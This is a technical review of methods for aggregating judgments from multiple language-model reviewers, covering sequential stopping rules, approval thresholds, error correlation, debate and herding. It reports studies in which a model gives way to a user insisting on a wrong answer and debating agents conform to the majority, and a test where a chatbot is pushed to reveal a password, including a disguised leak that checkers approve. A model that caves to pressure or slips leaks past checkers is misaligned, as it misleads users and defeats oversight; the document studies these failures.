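*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Morandi, 2026) tried this with debates in which three models answer a question, then revise their answers after reading one another's. After each round, a judge model scored how closely the three agreed. Morandi used 40 labelled items from each benchmark to estimate how these scores differed between useful and unhelpful agreement, then applied Wald's test.

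On GSM8K the debates stopped after 1.01 rounds on average. They used 4 calls instead of the 15 in a five-round debate and were right on 97% of questions instead of 99%. On MMLU the scores were nearly the same whether the agreed answer was right or wrong, so the running total hardly moved and 99.5% of the debates ran to the eight-round limit. They cost twice as much as five-round debates and were about as accurate. A rule that stopped on agreement alone would have stopped sooner, but its confidence would have been unrelated to correctness.

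The starting odds matter here as they do in a weighted vote. If only one patch in ten is bad, a single vote to accept at p = 0.7 makes the patch 95.5% likely to be good, but reaching 95% confidence that a patch is bad takes seven more votes to reject than to accept.

### Two specialists

Wald's test determines when to stop but not whom to ask next. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) work out both decisions together in *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification*. They conclude, in the words of their subtitle, that "Two LLMs are (Almost) All You Need".

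In their model, each source has a price per call, an average response time and two accuracies, one for each possible truth. The team wants to reach a set confidence at the lowest combined cost of calls and waiting. What matters is how much evidence a call adds, on average, towards the truth. This can differ greatly between good and bad patches:

| Model | Accepts good patches | Rejects bad patches | Evidence per call, good patch | Evidence per call, bad patch |
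|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 60% | 0.70 | 1.14 |
| 2 | 60% | 95% | 1.14 | 0.70 |

Model 1 catches fewer bad patches than model 2 but is the better specialist for them because it rarely rejects a good patch. Each of its rejections provides 2.48 units of evidence, compared with 0.87 for a rejection by model 2. If the models have different prices, the specialist is the one with the lowest price per unit of evidence, including the cost of waiting.

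The team asks the specialist for bad patches while the evidence suggests that the patch is bad, and the other specialist while the evidence suggests that it is good. The team stops asking when the evidence reaches one of Wald's boundaries, adjusted for how common bad patches are.

Li, Liang and colleagues show that this policy is nearly the best possible by deriving a lower bound on the cost of any policy. Reaching an error rate of α requires about ln((1 − α) / α) of evidence on average, whichever answer is true. For 99.9% confidence, this is 6.9. On a bad patch, model 1 supplies that much in about 6.0 calls and model 2 in about 9.9, so no mixture of the two can do much better than 6.0. The team doesn't know in advance which model is better for the patch, but the evidence soon shows which one to use. The expected number of calls to the wrong model stays bounded as α shrinks, so the ratio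 of the policy's cost to the lower bound approaches 1. Using either model alone would take about 8.0 calls on average if good and bad patches were equally common.

The gap can be much larger. In one of their examples, each model supplies five times as much evidence under one truth as under the other. The best single model costs up to three times as much as the pair if the cost of waiting is proportional to the delay, and up to thirteen times as much if it is proportional to the square of the delay.

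The "almost" is needed because, for less strict targets, the optimal policy may use every available model. For example, when the evidence already leans one way, the best model to ask may be one whose disagreement would be strong enough to decide the answer immediately.

They also compare asking in sequence with fixing all the calls in advance. When each vote is only slightly better than chance and the target is very strict, the best fixed plan costs four times as much. A fixed plan must include enough votes to overcome an unlucky run, and the team pays for them even when no such run occurs. At p = 0.7, the ratio is about 2 for an accuracy of 96.7%, as in the comparison of 19 votes with 9.3, and it approaches 3.9 as the target gets stricter.

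The experiments used μ-MATH, which has 1,084 proposed solutions to university-level maths problems, each labelled correct or incorrect. Li, Liang and colleagues measured the accuracies, prices and response times of 18 models on this dataset. They then simulated the two-specialist policy and compared it with a near-optimal policy that could use all 18. The two-specialist policy's extra cost was largest when the required confidence was low and fell to a few percent at higher confidence levels.

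The simulations draw each response at random from the model's measured accuracy, so they don't test the policy on real repeated answers. This builds in the theory's assumption that, once the truth is fixed, every output is independent of all earlier ones, including those from the same model. Suppose a model accepts 20% of wrong solutions overall but accepts one particular wrong solution 90% of the time. Repeated calls in the simulation would soon show that this solution is wrong, but real repeated calls would mostly accept it. The policy asks the same specialist more often as the target gets stricter, so the assumption is least plausible at strict targets, where the theory predicts the greatest benefit.

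### What correlation does to the confidence

Four unanimous votes at p = 0.7 give 97% confidence if errors are independent. Under the Beta mixture used earlier for three correlated votes, with ρ = 0.4, they give 83%. That mixture has a = 1.05 and b = 0.45, and the odds that four matching votes are right are

(1.05 × 2.05 × 3.05 × 4.05) / (0.45 × 1.45 × 2.45 × 3.45) = 4.8

compared with 29.6 for independent votes. Further agreement helps very slowly:

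| Unanimous votes | Confidence if independent | Confidence at ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 2 | 84.5% | 76.7% |
| 4 | 96.7% | 82.8% |
| 8 | 99.9% | 87.8% |
| 16 | over 99.99% | 91.5% |
| 42 | over 99.99% | 95.0% |

A team that ignored the correlation and stopped at a lead of four would expect the test to give 96.7% accuracy but would be right on only 74.1% of items. This is lower than 83% because many items reach a lead of four only after a mixed run of votes, which is a sign of a hard item. Requiring a larger lead would barely help, since even an unlimited number of votes gives only 74.6%.

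Morandi simulated a milder form of correlation, in which each debate round resembles the one before. As the latent correlation between neighbouring rounds rose from 0 to 0.6, one error rate rose from 1.5% to 6.5% and the other from 1.7% to 7.2%. Morandi considers this acceptable because the target was 5%, but both rates more than quadrupled. The simulated correlation also fades as rounds get further apart, whereas a misleading patch misleads the same model every time.

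### Discounting, capping and switching

One remedy is to give repeated votes less weight. Under the same Beta mixture, the kth vote in an unbroken run adds ln((a + k − 1) / (b + k − 1)) to the total. The first vote adds 0.85, the second 0.35, the third 0.22 and the fourth 0.16. A rougher method divides the ordinary total by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, the factor behind the effective number of votes. For four unanimous votes this gives 3.39 / 2.2, or 1.54, which corresponds to 82% confidence. With more votes this method is stricter than the mixture, because the total can never exceed 0.85 / 0.4, or about 2.1, which corresponds to 89% confidence. The team could therefore never reach 95%, however many times it asked the same source.

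A team can also set such a cap directly from labelled items, by measuring how often a source is right when all its answers agree. If it is right 90% of the time, it should never contribute more than ln(0.9 / 0.1), or 2.20, however many times it is asked. Reaching the boundary of 2.94 then requires evidence from another source, and one agreeing vote from an independent reviewer with accuracy 0.7 is enough. The same method works for a whole panel. Kohli's nine judges were right on 90.9% of the MNLI items on which they all agreed, so a unanimous vote should count for 2.3, whereas assuming independence would give about 8.5.

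The third remedy is to switch to a different source. In the mixture example, two matching votes from one model give 76.7% confidence. A third matching vote from the same model raises this to 80.4%, but one from an equally accurate model with independent errors raises it to 88.5%. With real models, the result of switching usually falls between these last two figures, because even models from different families share many errors. The advantage of switching may therefore be small on some tasks.

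Switching to a second model can still correct an error that no discount would, because the second model may most often give a different answer. Liu, Li and colleagues suggest trying another model, or asking a person, after BARS refuses. Komiyama and colleagues mix models from the start by choosing one at random for each sample, with fixed probabilities. On the 2025 AIME contest, unlimited voting would score 90.0% with gpt-oss-20b, 73.0% with Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, and 93.3% with a mixture of the two. The gain over gpt-oss-20b alone is one of the contest's 30 problems, and they chose the mixture using those same problems. In a fairer test, they learned the probabilities on the 2024 contest and applied them to the 2025 one. The mixture matched or beat its best member in 106 of 165 sets of three models.

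## How many approvals to require

Wald's test lets a team ask for more evidence before accepting a patch than before rejecting one. A panel of fixed size can do the same by changing its approval threshold. Under a *k-of-n rule*, the team accepts a case if at least k of its n reviewers approve. With three reviewers, k = 2 is a majority vote and k = 3 requires unanimity. The best k depends on how serious each kind of mistake is, and less strongly on how often reviewers make the same mistakes.

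### The price of each mistake

The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, used k-of-n rules to study how firms screen projects. If a firm accepts a share A_G of good cases and a share A_B of bad ones, its loss can be written as

loss = (1 − A_G) + κ × A_B

κ = (share of bad cases × cost of accepting one) / (share of good cases × cost of rejecting one)

Rejecting everything gives a loss of 1, and accepting everything gives a loss of κ. If one patch in ten is bad, and merging a bad patch does nine times as much harm as rejecting a good one, κ is 1. If it does 36 times as much harm, κ is 4.

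Suppose each of three reviewers approves good patches with probability 0.8 and bad ones with probability 0.25, and their errors are independent. The table shows the results under each rule.

| Approvals required | Good accepted | Bad accepted | Loss, κ = 0.1 | Loss, κ = 1 | Loss, κ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 99.2% | 57.8% | 0.07 | 0.59 | 2.32 |
| 2 of 3 | 89.6% | 15.6% | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
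| 3 of 3 | 51.2% | 1.6% | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| One reviewer alone | 80.0% | 25.0% | 0.23 | 0.45 | 1.20 |

A majority is best when κ is 1, and unanimity when κ is 4. The two rules treat a patch differently only if it gets exactly two approvals, which happens to 38.4% of good patches and 14.1% of bad ones. The ratio is 2.7, so the third approval is worth requiring once κ exceeds 2.7. By the same reasoning, one approval is enough if κ is below 0.23.

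Sah and Stiglitz proved that a majority is best when κ is 1 and reviewers are equally likely to err on good and bad cases. A worse pool of cases raises κ and therefore the best threshold. They also accounted for the cost of reviewing. In this example, if reviewers work in sequence and stop at the first rejection, requiring unanimous approval takes an average of 2.4 reviews for a good patch and 1.3 for a bad one, instead of three.

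Replacing one vote with a more accurate one can change the decision only if the number of approvals is k or k − 1. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, had seven models judge 3,241 AI-written programs, then replaced one randomly chosen vote with the result of running a fifth of each program's tests. Accuracy rose by 11.2 points on the 16% of programs where the vote was 4–3, and couldn't change on the rest. Replacing a vote from the majority side instead raised overall accuracy from 82.4% to 85.6%. Using the partial tests alone, without the panel, was more accurate still, at 87.6%.

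### Shared errors and the threshold

If all three reviewers always vote the same way, every patch gets either three approvals or none. Every threshold then gives the same loss as a single reviewer. The next table shows how the losses converge. It uses the Beta mixture from earlier sections, with the same error correlation ρ for good and bad patches.

| Rule | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
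| 1 of 3, κ = 1 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| 2 of 3, κ = 1 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 3 of 3, κ = 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| 1 of 3, κ = 4 | 2.32 | 1.79 | 1.38 | 1.20 |
| 2 of 3, κ = 4 | 0.73 | 1.08 | 1.19 | 1.20 |
| 3 of 3, κ = 4 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 1.03 | 1.20 |

In every column, the three rules' losses average to the loss of a single reviewer, because a patch with s approvals passes exactly s of the three rules. The best threshold is therefore never worse than a single reviewer, but a badly chosen threshold can be worse.

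When κ is 4 and ρ is 0.8, even requiring unanimity gives a loss above 1, so the team would do better to reject every patch. One approval multiplies the odds that a patch is good by only 3.2 (0.8 / 0.25), which isn't enough at this κ, and two more approvals from highly correlated reviewers add little.

Reviewers who approve almost everything cause a similar problem. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge AI-written feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Most of the models approved over 96% of the valid comments but caught less than 25% of the invalid ones. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid comments. Rejecting any comment that at least four models judged invalid raised this to 30.9% and still approved 95.5% of the valid ones.

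About 7.5% of the comments were invalid. At these rates, the veto is better than accepting everything if showing an invalid comment does more than about 1.8 times the harm of withholding a valid one. If it does more than about 17 times the harm, showing students no feedback is better. Jain and colleagues chose the number four using comments that people had already labelled, so it may not suit other tasks.

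A four-vote veto is the same as requiring 11 approvals out of 14 only if every model answers. In this study, 9.7% of the verdicts were initially missing or unusable. A rule that counts approvals treats a missing verdict as a rejection, while one that counts rejections treats it as an approval.

### Thresholds for 28 models

*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) measured how much a panel gains from choosing its threshold by cost, and how much more it gains from accounting for correlation. The study tested 28 models, 20 of them open-weight, on four screening tasks.

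| Task | Cases | What makes a case bad |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | 400 claims with evidence | The evidence refutes the claim |
| Maths | 400 worked solutions | One planted arithmetic error |
| Code review | 357 short programs | A small edit that makes a test fail |
| Truthfulness | 400 answers to questions | The answer is a misconception |

Each model voted on every case once at temperature 0 and three times at temperature 0.7, for 174,384 votes in total. Li and Hai estimated each model's approval rates and the latent correlation between each pair of voters, separately for good and bad cases. Open-weight models from different families had average latent correlations of 0.58 on good cases and 0.60 on bad ones. Repeated votes from one model had a median latent correlation of 1.00, and taking the majority of three such votes lowered the loss by only 0.001.

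They made these estimates from the odd-numbered cases and tested them on the even-numbered ones, using panels of three to nine votes and five values of κ from 0.25 to 4. A Gaussian model with a separate correlation for each pair predicted the losses with an R² of 0.967 (1 would be perfect). Assuming independence lowered this to 0.840. They then used each set of predictions to choose thresholds.

| How the threshold was chosen | Average loss on held-out cases |
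|---|---|
| Majority | 0.603 |
| By cost, assuming independence | 0.525 |
| By cost, with measured correlations | 0.508 |

Together, the two steps reduced the loss by 15.7%. Choosing by cost accounted for 82% of the reduction, and modelling correlation accounted for the other 18%, a gain of 0.017 (95% confidence interval 0.007 to 0.023). The two methods chose different thresholds in 41% of cases, so neighbouring thresholds must often have had similar losses.

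The 82% figure partly reflects the design of the test. A majority vote ignores κ, so it does worse the further κ is from 1. The cost-based method also uses each model's approval rates, which lets it correct for models that approve too readily. Nearly all the benefit came from panels that included different models, where the total reduction was 19.9%, compared with 2.0% for repeated votes from one model.

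Li and Hai's correlation estimates are rough. They had to adjust about 77% of the correlation matrices, which were mathematically impossible as first estimated. A team with enough labelled cases could avoid estimating correlations by calculating each threshold's loss directly from past votes, since a panel of nine has only nine thresholds to compare. Li and Hai's baselines don't include this simpler method.

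The correlations also depend on the prompt. The main tests asked for a one-word verdict. When eleven of the open-weight models reasoned step by step instead, their correlation on bad cases fell in fact-checking and truthfulness. For the eight models accessed through companies' interfaces, the estimates were too uncertain to show a change. A team that changes its prompt should recheck its approval threshold.

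### When unanimous approval is weak evidence

A k-of-n rule assumes that more approvals always make a case more likely to be good. This assumption can fail if reviewers' errors are more correlated on bad cases than on good ones. Suppose nine reviewers each approve good patches with probability 0.8, independently. For nine-tenths of bad patches, each reviewer's probability of approving is 0.2. The remaining tenth have their bug in a file that reviewers rarely open, and for those the probability is 0.98. The correlation between reviewers' errors is then 0 on good patches and 0.27 on bad ones.

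| Approvals out of nine | Share of good patches | Share of bad patches | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.6% | 1.5% | 4.4 |
| 6 | 17.6% | 0.25% | 69 |
| 7 | 30.2% | 0.15% | 199 |
| 8 | 30.2% | 1.5% | 20 |
| 9 | 13.4% | 8.3% | 1.6 |

Seven approvals out of nine are much stronger evidence that a patch is good than nine out of nine. A good patch usually gets a rejection or two by chance, while a patch with a well-hidden bug usually gets none. If κ is 4, the team should accept patches with five to eight approvals and reject those with nine. This rule has a loss of 0.29, compared with 0.49 for the best k-of-n rule. The team might also inspect patches with nine approvals instead of rejecting them.

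Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same effect in police line-ups. They assumed that a witness picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time, but that in a biased line-up a witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three. Gunn and colleagues connect this to a rule in the Talmud that a defendant went free if every judge of the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, voted to convict.

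It isn't clear how often this happens with AI panels. In the Gaussian model, each extra approval is further evidence that a case is good whenever the correlations on good and bad cases are equal, and Li and Hai's averages of 0.58 and 0.60 are nearly equal. The gap was larger for individual pairs of models. Kohli's nine judges were also right more often when unanimous than when split.

Unanimous approval can still add no information. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) asked three small models to judge factual claims without looking anything up. Some claims were true, and others had a number or name changed.

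| Claims and rule | True claims accepted | Altered claims accepted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, 2 of 3 | 58.1% | 42.7% | 1.36 |
| Numbers, 3 of 3 | 27.3% | 20.1% | 1.36 |
| Names, 2 of 3 | 63.9% | 11.9% | 5.4 |
| Names, 3 of 3 | 39.4% | 3.5% | 11.3 |

For numbers, requiring a third approval roughly halved the acceptance of both true and altered claims, so the evidence was only about as strong as before. If κ is above 1.36, rejecting every claim is better than using either rule. For names, the third approval doubled the strength of the evidence. When the same models received a trusted reference text for each claim, they no longer unanimously accepted any altered claim of either kind.

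### Checking until an answer passes

When a model writes the cases, a team can have it replace a rejected case with a new one. *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, 2026) describes a method for this called Repeated Checking with Regeneration. One model writes an answer, and a checking model votes on it in n separate calls. If fewer than k votes approve the answer, the first model writes a new one and the process repeats. Rejecting a good answer only means making another attempt, so the team can set a target failure rate instead of choosing κ.

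Let b be the share of answers that are bad, and let c be the cost of one check relative to the cost of writing an answer. P_g and P_b are the probabilities that a good or a bad answer gets at least k approvals. Then

failure rate = bP_b / (bP_b + (1 − b)P_g)

cost per accepted answer = (1 + nc) / (bP_b + (1 − b)P_g)

The team calculates both for many combinations of n and k, then picks the cheapest one that meets its target.

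In one test, a scripted user insisted on a wrong answer after GPT-4o-mini had solved a maths problem, and the model's final answer was wrong 62% of the time. Checkers approved 72.9% of right answers and 20.6% of wrong ones, and each check cost 0.293 times as much as an answer. For a target failure rate of 1%, the cheapest choice is to require six approvals out of nine. The formulas predict that this would give a failure rate of 0.7% at 12 times the cost of an unchecked answer.

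That calculation gives all bad answers the same approval rate, although some are more convincing than others. Watts and Sokol's second estimator gives each sampled answer its own approval rate. Like Eckhardt and Lee's difficulty model, it assumes only that checks of the same answer are independent.

They compared both estimators with 1,000 accepted answers to the maths problem and 1,000 from a customer service chatbot that a user tried to trick into revealing a password.

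| Test | Predicted failures, one rate for all bad answers | Predicted failures, separate rates | Actual failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problem | 15.5% | 17.2% | 15.6% |
| Password | 2.2% | 4.2% | 3.2% |

Watts and Sokol say they required four approvals out of six, but with that threshold their first formula gives 3.7% and 0.4%. With a threshold of three, it gives 15.5% and 2.2%, which are the printed figures, so the tests probably used three.

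The choice of estimator matters more when the target failure rate is lower. For a target of one failure in a trillion on the password task, the first estimator predicts a cost 41 times that of an unchecked answer, and the second predicts 160 times. Both extrapolate from only 50 sampled answers.

Their proof that failures can become arbitrarily rare also assumes that the answer with the highest approval rate is safe. Suppose one chatbot answer in 1,000 leaks the password in a disguised form, and checkers approve these leaks 98% of the time and safe answers 95.3% of the time. A sample of 50 answers would probably contain no such leak. Yet these leaks alone would make up 0.15% of accepted answers if all six of six checkers had to approve, and 0.5% if all fifty of fifty did.

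## When contributors influence or rely on one another

In Watts and Sokol's method, each check is a separate call, and no checker sees what the others decided. In many other teams, reviewers read earlier comments before adding their own, AI agents discuss a question before they vote, or several agents may summarise the same document. The way a team collects judgments can therefore make sources less independent than they were at the start.

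### Seeing earlier verdicts

Suppose reviewers judge a patch in turn, and each sees the earlier verdicts but not the reasons for them. Good and bad patches are equally common, and each reviewer's private impression is independently right with probability 0.7. The first reviewer follows their own impression. If the second reviewer's impression conflicts with the first verdict, the evidence is balanced, so the second reviewer flips a coin.

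If the first two reviewers both approve, the patch is about 75% likely to be good. A third reviewer who thinks it looks bad would still put that chance at 57%, and so approves it too. Because the third reviewer would approve either way, the fourth learns nothing new from that approval, and everyone afterwards approves for the same reason. Economists call this an *information cascade*.

The first two verdicts are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595 and both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195. If they differ, they cancel out and the process starts again with the next pair. The cascade is therefore right with probability 0.595 / (0.595 + 0.195), or 75.3%. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, give the general formula:

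P(correct cascade) = p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²))

A thousand reviewers who judge in turn and see the earlier verdicts are therefore less reliable than three who vote in private, whose majority is right 78.4% of the time. This happens even though each reviewer makes the best use of what they know.

Putting a slightly more accurate reviewer first makes things worse. If the first reviewer has an accuracy of 0.71, the second has no reason to flip a coin when their own evidence conflicts with the first verdict, so every later reviewer copies that verdict, which is right 71% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that judges of the Sanhedrin voted in inverse order of seniority, and that some courts, such as those of the US Navy, still do something similar. The problem disappears if reviewers share their evidence instead of their verdicts, because later reviewers can then combine it.

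AI agents also follow one another. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had agents choose 4 of 48 unfamiliar songs by title, read the lyrics and decide which to recommend. In some runs, the agents saw how many recommendations each song already had. When the songs were also listed in order of popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to agents who saw no counts did. This was true of all 13 models, each tested separately.

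Hashemi and colleagues compared these results with a 2006 experiment in which people downloaded songs. The agents' choices moved further from independent judgment than people's did, about four times as far when the songs were listed by popularity and nine times as far when the order was random. People's later choices moved back towards their independent tastes in 15 of 16 groups, but the models' choices did not consistently do so. Reasoning models herded less than other models. The comparison is rough because people listened to the songs, while the agents read lyrics. The experiment also measures influence and not lost accuracy, because taste in songs has no right answer.

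### Social influence on estimates

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues studied social influence using questions with known answers in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011). They put 144 students into groups of 12 and asked for numbers such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy. Each student answered every question five times. Between rounds, the students saw the group's average estimate, everyone's estimates or nothing, depending on the question. They earned money for accuracy but not for agreeing with one another.

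Students who saw others' estimates moved closer together and became more confident than those who saw nothing, but the group's collective estimate hardly improved. Individuals did become more accurate, as this identity for squared errors shows:

error of the average = average individual error − diversity

If diversity falls and the error of the average stays the same, the average individual error must fall by the same amount. Discussion can therefore make individual estimates more accurate without improving their average. It can also mislead anyone who takes a narrow range of estimates as a sign of certainty, because as the range narrowed, the truth ended up nearer its edge and sometimes outside it.

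Other experiments have found that influence improves collective estimates. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people, including those of Lorenz and colleagues. Interaction was more likely to help when a few of the first estimates were very large, which distorts a simple average. When the estimates were closer to a bell curve, giving some people more influence than others made the average worse.

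That benefit doesn't necessarily require discussion. In the data of Lorenz and colleagues, the simple average of first estimates was closer to the truth than individual estimates in only 21.3% of cases. Averaging the logarithms, which limits the effect of huge guesses, raised that share to 77.1%.

### AI agents that talk before voting

In *multi-agent debate*, as in Morandi's experiments, AI agents revise their answers after reading one another's, and they usually vote at the end. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debate with a vote on the agents' first answers. Five agents running on the same model took seven tests, which covered subjects including arithmetic, medicine and common sense. The table shows average accuracy when every agent sees every other agent's answers.

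| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Majority of five, no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Debate, 2 rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, 3 rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Debate, 5 rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

For Qwen, voting beat two-round debate only because of arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and debate 76%. Both averaged about 73% on the other six tests. For Llama, voting was still 2.5 points ahead without arithmetic. Debate did slightly better than voting (84.2% after two rounds, compared with 82.4%) on one test of medical knowledge where the agents played different roles, such as doctor and psychologist.

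Choi and colleagues explain these results with a model in which each agent keeps a tally of points for every possible answer. An agent gives an answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the points, then adds a point for each answer it sees from others. Suppose all agents start with 7 points for the right answer and 3 for a wrong one. After an agent sees five answers, of which 3.5 are right on average, its expected tally is 10.5 to 4.5, so the right answer's expected share is still 70%. This share is a *martingale*, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present one.

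On average, debate in this model leaves each agent as accurate as before but makes the agents' answers more alike. A majority vote of five independent agents, each with an accuracy of 70%, is right 83.7% of the time. If debate makes them always agree without changing their average accuracy, the vote is right only 70% of the time. However, the model leaves out persuasion, because agents count good and bad arguments equally, so the theorem doesn't rule out that arguments help. The experiments are stronger evidence against this, since the agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat across rounds.

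*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) measures how debate changes the variety of answers in groups of up to 30 agents. Its "effective team size" is 2 to the power of H, where H is the entropy of the agents' answers in bits. The effective size is 4 if the answers divide equally among four options and 1 if all the agents agree. This measure is different from the effective number of votes used in earlier sections.

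They compared three ways of revising answers over two further rounds. In debate, agents saw one another's answers. In self-correction, each saw only its own earlier answer. In the third condition, agents saw answers to unrelated problems. With 30 Qwen agents on hard maths problems, the effective size was about 1.8 after debate and about 6 in the other two conditions.

The greater variety didn't make the vote much more accurate. Self-correction raised accuracy on these problems by 18.2 percentage points over a single agent's first answer, and debate raised it by 16.4. Most of the benefit seems to come from a second attempt, since self-correcting agents improved without seeing any relevant answers from others. Entropy measures variety whether or not the answers are correct, and many of the extra answers in the self-correction groups must have been wrong.

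Bertalanič and Fortuna report that thirty debating agents produced no more variety than one on a set of hard multiple-choice questions. The agents already agreed almost completely before they communicated (0.97 on a scale where 1 means that all give the same answer), so debate doesn't explain the lack of variety. Mixing models from three families raised the limit on effective size from about 1.2 to 1.9 on these questions and from 1.8 to 2.9 on the maths problems.

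In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), the same two researchers tested groups of ten agents running on small models. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as self-correction and was equally accurate or less so. In the most extreme case, agents adopted the group's most common answer 85.5% of the time. Agents conformed strongly even when each saw only two others' answers.

An agent that gives in may still hold information that its vote no longer reflects. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examines models' internal activity and finds that agents still represent their original premise after yielding to a majority.

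### Keeping the reasons without the influence

Voting counts answers without considering the arguments for them. If four agents make the same mistake and a fifth explains why it is a mistake, the four still outvote the fifth. Discussion could let the other agents consider that explanation, but *Minority Sentinel* (2026) observes that it could also pressure the fifth agent into silence.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, use a separate model to read the reasons after the agents have finished. Their system, AgentAuditor, works in four steps:

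1. Split each agent's reasoning into short steps.
2. Merge matching steps into a tree, so that agents who reason alike share a path.
3. At each point where the paths divide, show an auditing model the shared steps and the next few steps on each branch.
4. Follow the branch that the auditor finds best supported, and repeat until an answer remains.

Across four multi-agent systems and four tests, this was about 3.2 percentage points more accurate than majority voting. The next table covers problems the majority got right and problems the majority got wrong but at least one agent got right.

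| Test | Audit right when majority right | Audit right when only a minority right |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 97.3% | 65.4% |
| AMC | 91.7% | 81.8% |

The audit sometimes overturns a correct majority, so its net benefit depends on how common correct minorities are relative to correct majorities. On GSM8K, the audit helps overall if there is at least one correct minority for every 24 correct majorities. On AMC, a harder set of maths problems, the threshold is about one for every ten. The AMC percentages match 11 out of 12 and 9 out of 11, so they may be based on very few problems.

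The gains were much smaller with stronger models. On GSM8K, they were 3.3 to 4.1 points with a small Llama model and 0.4 to 0.7 with Qwen-7B. The auditor was also specially trained on problems with known answers to stop it from defaulting to the more popular branch. An ordinary AI judge did slightly worse than majority voting in three of the four systems. As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, an audit can't help when every agent follows the same wrong reasoning.

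These results support reading agents' reasons, but they don't support letting agents influence one another before they answer. A team can collect each agent's answer and reasons privately, then audit only the items where the answers differ.

### Many reports from one document

Agents that never communicate can still depend on one another through what they read. Suppose two reviewers each report that a patch failed a test, and such reports are right 70% of the time. If the reviewers ran separate tests with independent errors, the patch is 84.5% likely to be bad. If they both read the same test log, it is 70% likely to be bad, even though their reports could be word for word the same as in the first case.

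Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proves that no method that sees only the reports can reliably tell these situations apart. The name comes from Sybil attacks, in which one participant in a network pretends to be many. Bara calls a new report Z redundant if it adds no information about the truth Θ beyond the reports R that a team already has:

I(Θ; Z | R) = 0

The proposal is to record where each report's evidence came from and count evidence by origin. As with Dietrich and List's juries, ten summaries of one security advisory can't contain more information about the truth than the advisory itself. But two agents may notice different things in the same source, so a second summary can still be useful.

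A simple calculation shows how much. Suppose a document's own error has variance s², each reading adds an error with variance e², and the errors of two readings have correlation γ. The average of m readings then has variance

s² + e² × (γ + (1 − γ)/m)

Bara measured a γ of 0.719 for repeated readings by one AI agent. If s² and e² are both 1, one reading has a variance of 2, and unlimited readings of the same document lower it only to 1.72. Reading two independent documents once each lowers it to 1 if the reading errors are unrelated.

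Bara tested the idea with more than 20,000 model calls on artificial documents. A method that assumed the reports were independent estimated an unknown quantity and gave a range of plausible values. The range contained the true value 94.0% of the time with one report, but only 26.3% of the time with 32 reports on the same evidence, because the method narrowed the range as if each report added new evidence. Spreading a fixed number of reports over more independent documents removed this shortfall.

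Removing reports that look alike is a poor substitute for recording where they came from. Bara tested a filter that groups similar reports and counts the groups. Changing how the reports presented their evidence altered the count by 1.4 groups on average, but a fourfold change in the number of independent origins altered it by only 0.04, which is within chance variation. Such a filter can discard independent reports because they are worded alike, and keep several rewordings of a single claim.

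A record of origins shows which reports share a document, but a team still has to estimate how strongly those reports' errors correlate. A log of what agents read can't show which claims they learned in training, and someone with an interest in the outcome might falsify the log.

### Why people check less when others also check

Shared responsibility can weaken a panel even if its members never see one another's work. Suppose each reviewer loses $100 if the group makes the wrong decision, and checking a patch takes $6 worth of effort. A reviewer who checks is right 70% of the time, and one who doesn't check votes at random. Checking therefore raises a lone reviewer's accuracy by 20 percentage points, which is worth $20.

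In a group of three, one person's vote matters only if the other two disagree. If both of them check, this happens 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), so a third check is worth 0.42 × $20, or $8.40. In a group of five, if the other four all check, they split evenly 26% of the time. A fifth check is then worth $5.29, which is less than it costs, so one member would be better off not checking.

If all reviewers behave alike, they settle on a probability of checking at which nobody gains by changing their own behaviour.

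| Reviewers | Chance that each one checks | Majority right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 100% | 78.4% |
| 5 | 81% | 78.4% |
| 7 | 29% | 62.5% |
| 9 | 0% | 50.0% |

*Jury Size and the Free Rider Problem* (Mukhopadhaya, 2003) shows that a larger jury can make worse decisions when paying attention takes effort. Under such conditions, seven reviewers can be less accurate than one, and nine can be no better than a coin flip.

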